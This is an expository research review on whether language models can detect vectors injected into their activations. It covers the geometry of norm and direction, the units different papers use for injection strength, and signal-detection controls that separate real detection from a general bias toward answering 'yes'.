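# Do language models sense how strongly their activations were perturbed without knowing what was added?

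## The experiment and the three explanations it leaves open

Several research groups have tested whether a language model can report on changes to its own internal state. They add a vector to the model's activations partway through its computation and ask it in ordinary English whether it notices anything. Some models answer yes on a fair share of the trials with an added vector, and almost never on trials without one. The same models are usually much worse at identifying what the vector represents. When they answer yes, they might be responding to the size of the disturbance alone, to disturbances in certain directions, or to what the vector represents.

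### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. It can be pictured as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space, with a direction and a length, also called the norm.

The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Each layer reads the vector at a token position, computes an update from it, and adds that update to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Parts of each layer called attention heads carry information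 from one token position to another. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a term to it. Later layers read only the total, which has no marker separating what earlier layers wrote from what was added from outside. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. If a model does report an injection, some later computation has to detect from the total that something is abnormal.

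Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used such additions to control what a model writes without changing its weights. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the stream at a chosen layer while the model processed a third prompt. When the vector came from sentences about constantly discussing weddings, the model continued an unrelated opening about meeting a friend with talk of a wedding.

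In symbols, an injection replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the added vector and α is the injection strength. The vector fixes a direction, and the strength scales its length. The same injection can have different effects in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, since the outcome also depends on the state it lands in and on what the remaining layers do with it.

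Strengths from different papers are not comparable. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, multiply the raw difference between two activations by the strength, without adjusting the difference's length. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first scale the vector to length one, so a strength of 5 adds a vector of length 5. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, scale the vector by the length of the activation already in place, so a strength of 0.5 would add a vector half as long as that activation.

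### One trial of the injected-thought test

The test that started this line of work comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first put online in October 2025. To get a concept vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activation at one layer, on the last token before the model's reply begins. He then subtracts the average activation for the same request with 100 baseline words, such as "desks" and "gondolas", to remove what all such requests have in common. The main experiments use 50 words, some concrete ("denim", "milk") and some abstract ("secrecy", "peace").

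Each trial is a new conversation that never mentions bread. The user says they are an interpretability researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The assistant agrees in one word. The user then announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about. On an injection trial, Lindsey starts adding the concept vector at the line break just before the words "Trial 1" and keeps adding it at every later token, including those of the model's answer. On a control trial, he uses the same prompt but adds nothing.

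A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. Under the grading instructions, printed in the web edition of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a reply passes only if it is coherent, affirms that there is an injected thought, and then names the right concept or a closely related one. A reply that names the concept before claiming to have noticed something fails, because the model could have inferred the answer from its own output. (Ruling out that possibility is one of Lindsey's four criteria for calling a report introspective.) In one such failure, with the vector for "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, used the word while describing its mental state, and then corrected itself.

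Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine production models in the study, did best. Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of injection trials at a strength of 2 and at the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials.

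So the model failed on four trials out of five even at the most favorable setting. It usually denied detecting weak injections, and after strong ones it rambled about the concept or produced garbled text. Some replies fell in between, such as this one to the "ocean" vector: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the output, but the model didn't report an injection.

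The 20% detection rate is interesting because there were no false alarms. A model that simply agreed with the question's premise would have claimed injected thoughts on control trials too. But the effect is far from universal. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, whether their computation had changed. None did better than chance. The pooled score was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Small size alone cannot explain this, because some models in the same range detect injections in other studies. But Ferrara's interventions and questions differ from Lindsey's, so both results can be correct.

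### Whether, how strongly, where and what

Lindsey's pass rate counts only trials in which the model both detects the perturbation and names the concept that was added. A model that says "yes" and then names the wrong concept fails the trial, just like a model that says "no". Later studies tested detection and naming separately.

Detection means telling whether anything was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures it by comparing how often the model reports an injection on injection trials and on control trials. Only a gap between the two rates is evidence of detection, because a model that always says yes would have a perfect detection rate without detecting anything.

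Testing whether a model senses how strongly it was perturbed requires a comparison or a rating. Hahami and colleagues inject the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, say 7 and 3, and ask which sentence has the stronger injected thought. They then swap the strengths and ask again, which cancels out any bias toward answering "1" or "2".

Localization means identifying *where* the injection was made. Hahami and colleagues inject into one of ten sentences and ask the model for its number. Zou and colleagues use ten labeled tokens and also allow the answer "none", so a single reply covers both whether there was an injection and where. They take the answer from the model's scores for the first output token, before the model has written anything it could use as evidence.

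Correct answers are easiest to misread on identification, the question of what was injected. Adding a "bread" vector to a late layer makes the model more likely to output the word "bread", as Macar and colleagues observe, and this doesn't require the model to be aware of an injection. To measure this effect on its own, they begin the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and see how the model finishes the sentence. A model can also be right because it favors a particular answer. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when programming was the injected concept, but it also picked "programming" 43.0% of the time, on average, when the concept was something else.

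Success on one of these questions does not reliably predict success on another. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of usable replies, but its rate of correct naming was only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the peaks were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model falsely claimed detection in the control runs, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

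### Three explanations

Lindsey's basic comparison cannot show why a model says yes, because an injection trial differs from a control trial in several ways at once. On an injection trial, the residual stream receives a vector that has a certain length and direction and represents bread, while on a control trial it receives nothing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the related complaint that the trials on which the activations have been tampered with are also the only ones on which the model is in an odd state, so a correct "yes" does not show which of the two the model detected.

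*Size-only sensing* is the hypothesis that the report depends on how large the perturbation is and on nothing else. Singh and colleagues describe about the simplest device that would do the job, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a state passes a threshold. Such a rule could catch injections reliably, and if it also passed on the norm it could rate their strength, all without any trace of bread in the process. (Strictly, it reads the length of the whole state after the injection, which also depends on the angle between the added vector and what was there before.)

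*Direction-selective detection* is the hypothesis that perturbations in some directions trigger a report, while equally large perturbations in other directions do not. The model need not know what any of these directions represents. Lindsey leans toward this hypothesis when speculating about mechanisms. He suggests that the model may compare its activations with what would be expected in that context, and that this check may work only along certain directions, since the model detects some concepts much more readily than others.

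*Content access* is the hypothesis that the model's report draws on what the vector represents. A model with content access would say "bread" because it had registered a thought about bread, not only because the vector made the word more likely.

The three come apart when an experimenter varies one property of the added vector and holds the other fixed.

| Hypothesis | New direction, same size | New size, same direction |
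|---|---|---|
| Size-only sensing | Detection and strength ratings stay the same, even for a random direction. Naming is no better than steering and guessing would make it. | Detection and strength ratings rise with size, along the same curve for every direction. |
| Direction-selective detection | Detection rises or falls with the direction. The concept named need not match the one injected. | Detection rises with size along the sensitive directions and hardly at all along the others. |
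| Content access | The concept named changes to match the new vector, more often than steering alone would achieve. A direction that represents nothing leaves nothing to name. | The concept named stays the same for as long as the vector is strong enough to register and the model remains coherent. |

More than one of these hypotheses can be true, since a model might judge strength by size and still have some access to content. Evidence against size-only sensing is not evidence for content access, because direction-selective detection could also explain it. Lindsey tried a few random and reversed vectors. Later studies made it standard to compare vectors of the same size, which is usually called a norm-matched control.

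Ferrara objects to that control because two vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts, since the later layers may respond strongly to one and barely to the other. A model that sensed only the overall downstream disruption would then report some directions and miss others, so it would look direction-selective in a norm-matched test. Ferrara therefore argues for comparing vectors that cause equal downstream disruption.

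### A detector that cannot say what it detected

A model can respond to a particular direction without knowing what the direction means, as a single artificial neuron illustrates. Suppose the neuron multiplies each entry of the incoming perturbation by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and fires when the total exceeds 5. Suppose also that the weights form a vector of length one. A perturbation of length 10 makes the neuron fire if it points along the weights, because the total is 10, but not if it is at right angles to them, because the total is 0. The neuron's response depends on direction, but it outputs only a single number, and a later layer could not use that number to determine whether the direction stood for bread or for justice.

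A real model shows a similar pattern. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text, reported an injection on 61% of trials with a concept vector, 9% with a random vector of the same relative strength, and none without an injection. Strength alone cannot explain the gap between 61% and 9%. But the model named the right concept on only 3.3% of trials, less than the 8.7% it reached under steering alone, so there is no sign that it used the vectors' meaning. In the same study, by contrast, Gemma-3-27B both reported and named the injected concept on 34.7% of trials at its best-known setting, layer 37 of 62, without mistaking it for something in the image.

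Training can produce the same split between detection and identification. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman taught a small open model to detect concept vectors with 100% accuracy, and found that training on detection alone did little to improve its ability to identify them.

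## What an added vector does to the size and direction of an activation

Singh and colleagues imagined a norm-threshold detector, the simplest form of size-only sensing. Whether a transformer could contain one depends on how much an injection changes the activation's norm and whether the norm can affect later layers at all. A modest injection usually changes an activation's direction much more than its norm, and the next layers respond almost entirely to the change in direction.

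### One addition, worked through

Suppose the activation h has length ‖h‖ and the vector v has length one, so that the strength α is the length of what the experimenter adds. Let θ be the angle between h and v. Multiplying out the square of the sum gives the new length:

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α‖h‖ cos θ + α²

The injection also turns the activation through some angle φ, where

cos φ = (‖h‖ + α cos θ) / ‖h + αv‖

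If v is at right angles to h, cos θ is 0 and the formulas reduce to those of a right triangle:

‖h + αv‖ = √(‖h‖² + α²) and tan φ = α / ‖h‖

For small α, the tangent nearly equals the angle in radians, so the angle grows in proportion to α. The new length is approximately ‖h‖ + α²/(2‖h‖), so the increase in length grows with the square of α. For an activation of length 100, the numbers are as follows.

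| Added vector | New length | Cosine between old and new | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, at right angles | 100.5 | 0.995 | 5.7° |
| 20, at right angles | 102.0 | 0.981 | 11.3° |
| 100, at right angles | 141.4 | 0.707 | 45.0° |
| 300, at right angles | 316.2 | 0.316 | 71.6° |
| 10, in the same direction | 110.0 | 1.000 | 0° |

Increasing the added vector's length from 10 to 20 doubles the angle the activation turns and quadruples its gain in length, but that gain is still only 2%. The cosine is just as insensitive to small injections, since it only drops to 0.995 when the activation turns by almost 6 degrees.

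Treating a random direction as perpendicular to a given activation is a good approximation, because in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between them is typically about 1/64. Concept vectors can overlap more with the activation, and then the middle term of the first formula matters. That term can also be negative. If cos θ is −0.1, adding a vector of length 10 shortens the activation from 100 to 99.5, so a rule that flags unusually long activations would miss the injection.

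### Why the next layer hardly sees length

Each transformer layer has two parts, or sublayers: attention, and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. In most current language models, neither of them reads the residual stream directly. Each works from a rescaled copy. The usual method of rescaling is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of entries in x, g is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The denominator is the length of x divided by √d. If x becomes three times as long, the numerator and denominator both triple, so the copy stays the same. In practice the copy changes very slightly, because a tiny constant is added under the root to prevent division by zero. LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the entries, so it also discards any shift that is the same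 in every entry.

A pure change of length therefore has almost no effect on the next sublayer's output. But because that output stays about the same size, lengthening the stream reduces the relative weight of everything that later layers add. For example, if a sublayer adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to the stream, a stream of length 100 turns by 11.3 degrees, but a stream of length 200 turns by only 5.7 degrees.

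*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats this side effect as a design flaw. It proposes an architecture in which each layer's output is orthogonal to its input. Adding output along the residual stream's existing direction would mostly just increase the stream's norm, which the layers do not respond to.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) illustrates how little length matters in ordinary models. At an early layer of ten instruction-tuned models, Guda set aside a few directions closely tied to the predicted token and altered the rest, which made up more than 99% of the dimensions. Halving the length of this large component changed the models' next-token probabilities by an average of 0.047 nats, where 0 means no change. Randomly shuffling its entries and flipping their signs, which preserves its length but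 scrambles its direction, changed them by 2.846 nats, about sixty times as much. Scrambling is a much more drastic change than most injections, so the small effect of halving is more informative than the sixtyfold ratio, which is not a general measure of how much more direction matters than length.

### What "sensing the norm" could mean

An ordinary transformer thus cannot apply Singh and colleagues' rule literally, because no sublayer receives the norm as an input. But the direction of the rescaled copy carries information about the size of an injection. If v is added at right angles to the original activation and we ignore the learned weights, the copy's share along v is sin φ and its share along the original activation is cos φ.

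A neuron with weights along v could measure sin φ. For an activation of length 100, sin φ is 0.10 at a strength of 10, 0.71 at 100, 0.95 at 300 and 0.99 at 600. The signal grows with the ratio of the injection's strength to the activation's original length, but it levels off, so strengths of 300 and 600 would be hard to distinguish. A model relying on this signal would also need neurons sensitive to v.

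Alternatively, a neuron whose weights match what the stream normally contains at that point could detect the fall in cos φ. For a given strength, this fall is the same for every added direction at right angles to the activation, so detecting it is about as close to sensing size alone as the architecture allows. The signal is poor for weak injections, though, because cos φ falls by only 0.5% at a strength of 10.

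Some models can distinguish a stronger injection from a weaker one. They might do this by comparing how far the two activations have turned, or how strongly each one activates the same direction-sensitive neurons, rather than by measuring the activations' length.

### How much norms vary without any injection

Activation norms vary considerably in normal operation, most obviously with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined five layers in each of three models and found that the mean norm grew by a factor of 8.8 in Llama, 3.7 in Pythia and 3.1 in GPT-J. At each of these layers, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as large as in Llama. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by factors of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyzes. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude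 from the input embeddings to the final layers.

Much of this growth is roughly exponential. In GPT-2 XL the norm increases by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold over 36 layers. Normalization is a plausible reason, because a layer that receives only a rescaled copy of the activation cannot easily write the exact vector that would cancel old content, but it can outweigh that content by writing a longer vector.

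The norm of an activation can be quite stable at a fixed layer and position. Guda measured it at the last token of 40 similar short-answer prompts in seven models, and the standard deviation was between 2% and 4% of the mean. A vector added at right angles must be about a quarter as long as the activation to raise the norm by 3%, and a vector of that length turns the activation by 14 degrees. Even a model that could read its norms directly would have trouble using them to detect weak injections. More varied prompts would presumably make this even harder.

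Activation norms can differ greatly between tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) gives the ratio of the first token's norm to the norm elsewhere for sixteen models. The ratio peaks at 310 in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. It reaches 203 in Mistral-7B and 11 in Gemma-3-12B, but never exceeds 2.7 in the OLMo-2 models. In a Gemma-3-4B with random weights the ratio is 1, so training produces the imbalance.

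A few entries account for much of this excess. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found at most four such entries among the roughly 40,000 in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. These entries always occupied the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break, and their values barely changed from one input to the next. Setting the four entries to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their usual values made no difference. The model depends on them as constants, and they carry almost no information about the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in Gemma-3 they can exceed the largest number that the common float16 format can store.

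In injection experiments, one vector can therefore have very unequal effects at neighboring tokens. A vector of length 10 turns an ordinary activation of length 100 by 5.7 degrees, but an activation 310 times as long by less than 0.02 degrees. Lindsey starts injecting at a line break, one of the places where some models have massive activations. It is not publicly known whether the Claude models have them there.

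An added vector could also, at least in principle, change the length of a later activation by much more than the vector's own length. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry in the input to one feed-forward network controls whether a token develops massive activations. An earlier injection that changed this entry enough could create or remove them.

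### Unusual length and unusual position

An activation of ordinary length can still be very unusual. Suppose activations at some layer have a standard deviation of 50 units along one axis and 1 unit along another. Adding a 10-unit vector along the first axis moves an activation by a fifth of a standard deviation, which leaves it well within the normal range. Adding a 10-unit vector along the second axis moves it by ten standard deviations. A norm-matched comparison would treat these injections as equal because they have the same length.

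The Mahalanobis distance measures this kind of unusualness:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely activations spread in each direction. When the axes vary independently, the formula takes the number of standard deviations from the average along each axis, squares these numbers, adds them and takes the square root. By this measure, the first token in Llama 3.1 8B is not unusual compared with other first tokens, despite its huge norm.

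Real activations spread very unevenly across dimensions. For the same kind of short-answer prompts, Guda removed the direction of the predicted token and estimated that about four dimensions, out of thousands, carried most of the remaining variation between prompts.

A model that detected statistically unlikely activations would be more sensitive to added vectors in some directions than in others, even if it had no information about what those directions mean. A concept vector is a difference between real activations, so it tends to lie along directions in which activations vary widely. A random vector of the same length spreads across many directions in which activations hardly vary, so adding it should move an activation more standard deviations from the mean. This explanation can be tested, because it predicts that the model should detect random vectors more readily than concept vectors.

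However, Qwen3-VL-8B reported concept vectors far more often than random ones, and Zou and colleagues found that models located random vectors of matched length less often than chance. A detector that is equally sensitive to all directions is therefore an unlikely explanation for these results. The results are consistent with Lindsey's suggestion of a check that works only along certain directions.

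### Four units for one number

Researchers measure injection strength in at least four ways, and each keeps something different constant.

Hahami and colleagues use vectors of length one, so the strength is the length of what they add, and they use the same range of strengths at every layer. Because the norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, the same strength turns a late activation less than an early one. If the norm rises from 10 to 88 between two layers, a vector of length 5 turns the activation by about 27 degrees at the first layer and 3 degrees at the second.

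Lindsey measures strength in multiples of the concept vector's length after the subtraction. A strength of 2 adds twice the difference between, say, "bread" and the baseline words. Concepts that differ more from the baseline therefore get longer vectors at the same nominal strength. This could be part of the reason models in his experiments detected some concepts much more readily than others.

Zou and colleagues measure the strength of an added vector in units of the activation's norm. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, a given strength rotates the activation by the same angle at every layer and token, which makes this the clearest of the four units for describing geometry. The strengths still cannot be used to rank models by sensitivity, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each model to maximize its accuracy in locating injections.

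The remaining method sets injection strength by its effect on the model's behavior. The experimenter injects a concept while asking simple arithmetic questions and searches for the largest fraction of the activation norm at which the model still answers correctly. This limit is specific to the model, layer and concept, and all other strengths are multiples of it. The method comes closer to Ferrara's proposal to compare injections that disrupt the model equally. However, vectors of equal strength can differ in length, because a direction that easily disrupts arithmetic gets a shorter vector. A model that judged only length would then seem to give different ratings to injections of equal strength.

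The table shows what a strength of 0.5 would mean under each method, for an activation of length 100 and a vector at right angles to it. The example assumes that the raw concept vector has length 15 and that the model's arithmetic breaks down beyond an added length of 40.

| Unit of strength | Length added at strength 0.5 | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| A length of 1 | 0.5 | 0.3° |
| The concept vector's own length | 7.5 | 4.3° |
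| The activation's norm | 50 | 26.6° |
| The limit for arithmetic | 20 | 11.3° |

### How the perturbation fades

The perturbation changes as it passes through later layers. To follow it in Llama 3.1 8B, Hahami and colleagues ran the model with and without an injection and compared the two residual streams layer by layer. They computed the cosine between the streams and the ratio of their norms. They also measured how much of the difference still pointed along the injected vector:

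projection = (h_injected − h_baseline) · v

The cosine climbed back toward 1 over the following layers, and the projection decayed exponentially. They conclude that the network actively weakens perturbations.

The cosine alone would be weak evidence for this, because it can recover just because the original activation grows. Suppose an injection of length 100 is at right angles to an activation of length 100, giving a cosine of 0.707. If later layers extend the original activation to 880 and leave the injected vector unchanged, the cosine rises to 0.994. The projection is better evidence because it does not depend on the activation's length. If the injected vector simply stayed in the stream, the projection would remain α at every later layer. For the projection to shrink, later layers must add a component opposite to v, relative to what they add in the baseline run.

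However, the projection measures only the original direction. Later layers may have turned the disturbance into changes along other directions, including some that indicate something unusual happened. Attention heads may also have copied some of the disturbance to other tokens before it faded.

Guda observed a similar repair after a different intervention. At an early layer, he rotated the part of the activation that lies in a few high-variance directions by slightly more than 100 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, the deviation was below 2 degrees in all seven standard dense models. By a rough estimate, dilution alone could explain this only if that part of the stream grew about fiftyfold. Three models that route tokens through specialized subnetworks recovered less completely. On a more varied set of prompts, the largest of them, GPT-OSS 120B, was still off by 30 degrees.

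Hahami and colleagues try to explain why Llama 3.1 8B can compare and locate early injections but not late ones. They say that a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and that the disturbance fades before it can affect the output. The first reason is plausible. The second is less convincing, because a vector added at layer 20 has fewer layers in which to fade than one added at layer 2.

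The late injections may also have failed because of how strength was measured. The added vector had a fixed length while the residual stream grew across layers, so late injections were probably much smaller relative to the activations they entered. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the network, in a test where the vector's length was not fixed across layers, but the models and tasks differ too much for this result to settle the question. Repeating the Llama experiment with strengths scaled to the activation norm at each layer would show how much of the late failure comes from the choice of unit.

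## Separating detection from a general shift toward "yes"

An injection affects every later computation, including the one that produces the answer, so it can make a model more likely to say "yes" even if the model has sensed nothing. If this happens whatever the question is, it is an answer shift. Control trials without an injection cannot reveal an answer shift, because nothing in them would cause one.

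### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the willingness to say "yes". Psychologists use it to study judgments such as whether a faint tone was played. Here, a "yes" on an injection trial is a hit, and a "yes" on a control trial is a false alarm. The theory assumes that every trial produces some internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial but is higher on average when there is a signal. The answer is "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

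Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence on the two kinds of trial, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If the evidence follows normal curves of equal width, both can be computed from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

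Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.93) is about 1.5. Suppose one model says "yes" on 69% of injection trials and 31% of control trials, and a second says it on 93% and 69%. The second model has more hits, but d′ is 1 for both. The models differ only in their criterion, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

The framework seems to suit language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied it to models' judgments about texts and tested whether attempts to bias the answers would change the criterion but not sensitivity (d′). The criterion moved reliably in all 14 usable comparisons, and d′ in only three. Just including a sentence about the base rate moved the criterion by 0.42 on average. Lindsey's prompt contains such a sentence, which says that half of the trials will have an injection.

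The formulas assume that the threshold is the same on both kinds of trial, but an injection can change it. Suppose a model has no sensitivity, so its evidence has the same distribution with and without an injection. On control trials its threshold is two standard deviations above the average, so it says "yes" 2.3% of the time. If the injection lowers the threshold to the average, the model says "yes" on 50% of injection trials. The formula then gives a d′ of 2, which looks like good detection, although the true value is 0.

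An experimenter can expose this by making the same injection and asking a different question, one whose correct answer is "no". Lindsey did so with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and reported that injections did not make the models answer "yes" more often. But answer rates are a blunt measure of a shift. A more sensitive one is the logit difference:

L = logit("yes") − logit("no")

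L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". If an injection raises L by 5, a question that starts at −4 goes from a 1.8% chance of "yes" to 73%, counting only those two answers. A question that starts at −12 goes from 0.0006% to 0.09%, so the model still almost always says "no". If the first question asks about the injection and the second is a control, an equal shift on both would look like detection.

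### The yes/no test on Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues measured these logits directly. They showed Llama 3.1 8B a short sentence such as "The door opens slowly", injected a concept vector at that sentence's tokens, and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They ran 4,000 trials across ten concepts, eight layers and five injection strengths. Without an injection, the logit difference was −3.96, a strong preference for "no". They subtracted this baseline before scoring the answers.

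For injections of strength 5, the adjusted accuracy was 97.3% at layer 0, 70.1% at layer 4, and about 50% from layer 16 on. Guessing would score 50%. Even with 97.3% adjusted accuracy at layer 0, the model would still choose "no" about two times out of three, because the logit difference rose by an average of 3.19 to only −0.77.

They then made the same injections while asking factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" At layer 0 and strength 5, the logit difference on these questions rose by 3.22, slightly more than on the question about injected thoughts. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.01 logits. The near-zero difference matters more than the correlation, because two shifts can be perfectly correlated even if one is always twice as large. In this model, answers to the yes/no question give no evidence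 of detection beyond the general shift toward "yes".

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trains small models to report injections, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar control on the same model, which asked whether the model believes that 1+1=3. The correlation was again 0.999, and the average control signal was −0.006, which the paper takes as proof that there is no bias toward "yes". Hahami and colleagues' interpretation fits these numbers better, because a correlation that high means that the settings that favored "yes" on the detection question also favored it on the arithmetic question. And if the control signal is the plain logit difference, as the paper defines it, an average near zero would mean that the model was undecided about whether 1+1=3.

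In the LessWrong post *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet had reported the same pattern in Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model. The vector he added at the last token of the prompt was the difference between "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" and "Hi! How are you?" As he increased its strength, the logit difference rose in the same way for the question about an injected thought and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" It also varied across layers in the same way for both questions. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so a check based only on its answers would have counted this as detection.

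His result may depend on the vector. A commenter repeated the test in two Gemma 2 models with vectors made by Lindsey's method. For some concepts, such as "water", the curves for the two questions stayed close together, but for others, such as "sandwich" in the 9B model and "logic" in the 27B model, only the answers to the detection question shifted clearly toward "yes" at some strengths.

### A pull toward indecision

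Godet's explanation is that the injection confuses the model. Averaged over many kinds of questions, the logit difference is around zero, so scrambling the computation tends to bring a very negative value closer to zero. *Introspection or entropy?* develops this idea and tests it on 14 open-weight models from five families, injecting 50 concepts at seven layers and five strengths. "Entropy" in the title refers to how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

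A simple preference for "yes" would add a constant to every logit difference, so all questions should shift toward "yes" by the same amount. If injections instead compress the differences toward zero, confident "no" answers should shift toward "yes" and confident "yes" answers toward "no", while questions on which the model is undecided should hardly change.

For each model, the author subtracted the average shift toward "yes" on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The mean difference across all models was +0.013 logits (95% confidence interval −0.138 to +0.163). Results varied widely between models, from +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 in one with 32 billion. The size of the shift depended strongly on a question's baseline, and questions with the most negative baselines shifted the most.

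This also complicates the method of subtracting one shift from the other. Suppose an injection halves every logit difference. A detection question that starts at −4 rises by 2, and a factual question that starts at −10 rises by 5. Subtracting the factual shift from the detection shift gives −3, which is below the zero expected of a model that senses nothing, even though the injection halved both differences. If the starting points were reversed, the result would be +3 and would look like introspection. A fair control question needs about the same baseline as the detection question, and "Is the Earth flat?" may not have it.

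To separate compression from a preference for "yes", the author reversed the questions. The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and the factual questions became ones like "Is the Earth round?" If compression were the cause, the factual answers should now move toward "no". They did in several models, including Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B. In Mistral-123B they moved toward "yes", while the detection question moved toward "no", as it would if the model had detected the injection. Qwen-14B became more likely to say that an injection trial was a control trial. The pattern was much clearer when the author plotted individual questions by their baselines instead of averaging by model, but the reversed detection question remained hard to interpret. The author suspects that its wording confused some models.

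In a further test, the experimenter asked the model "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models shifted significantly further toward "yes" when the concepts matched than when they differed. This is evidence against these models knowing which concept was injected, but not against detection, because a model that noticed an injection without knowing its content would also respond similarly in both cases.

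Compression, a pull toward indecision, does not fully explain the Llama results either. From layer 8 on, the injections moved answers to the detection question slightly further from zero, by up to 0.42 logits on average from a baseline of −3.96. Answers to the control questions moved in the same direction. A shift common to all questions describes these results better.

### Removing the vector before the question

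In a reply to *Introspection or entropy?*, the *Latent Introspection* team pointed out that the post leaves the vector active while the model answers, which adds noise at the position where the experimenter reads the logits. *Latent Introspection* injects the vector only during the first exchange of the conversation and switches it off before asking the question, so the injection can affect later tokens only through what attention retrieves from the earlier ones.

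vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, used this procedure on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. With a short prompt, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.15% to 0.52%. With a longer prompt explaining how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, it rose from 0.76% to 53%. On factual questions with the same long prompt, the probability rose from 0.001% to 0.005%.

The probability of "yes" on the factual questions stayed tiny but rose fivefold, which is a shift of about 1.6 logits, so there was some general shift toward "yes". The detection question moved by about 5.0 logits, leaving roughly 3.4 that a uniform shift cannot explain. For "bread", the corresponding figures are about 3.5 and 1.1. Rounding makes the factual shifts imprecise. Compression explains these results less well than a uniform shift does, because the factual questions started much further from zero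 and should have moved more than the detection question, but they moved less.

*Latent Introspection* extended the test to nine concepts and more kinds of control question. With the explanatory document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9% on the detection question and by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers. Clear factual questions are weak controls when scored by probability. Opinion questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are better because they start near 50%, where a shift in the logits changes the probability most. The rise on the detection question equals about 4.4 logits, which would move a 50% probability of "yes" to about 99%. On the opinion questions, the probability moved by at most 8 percentage points.

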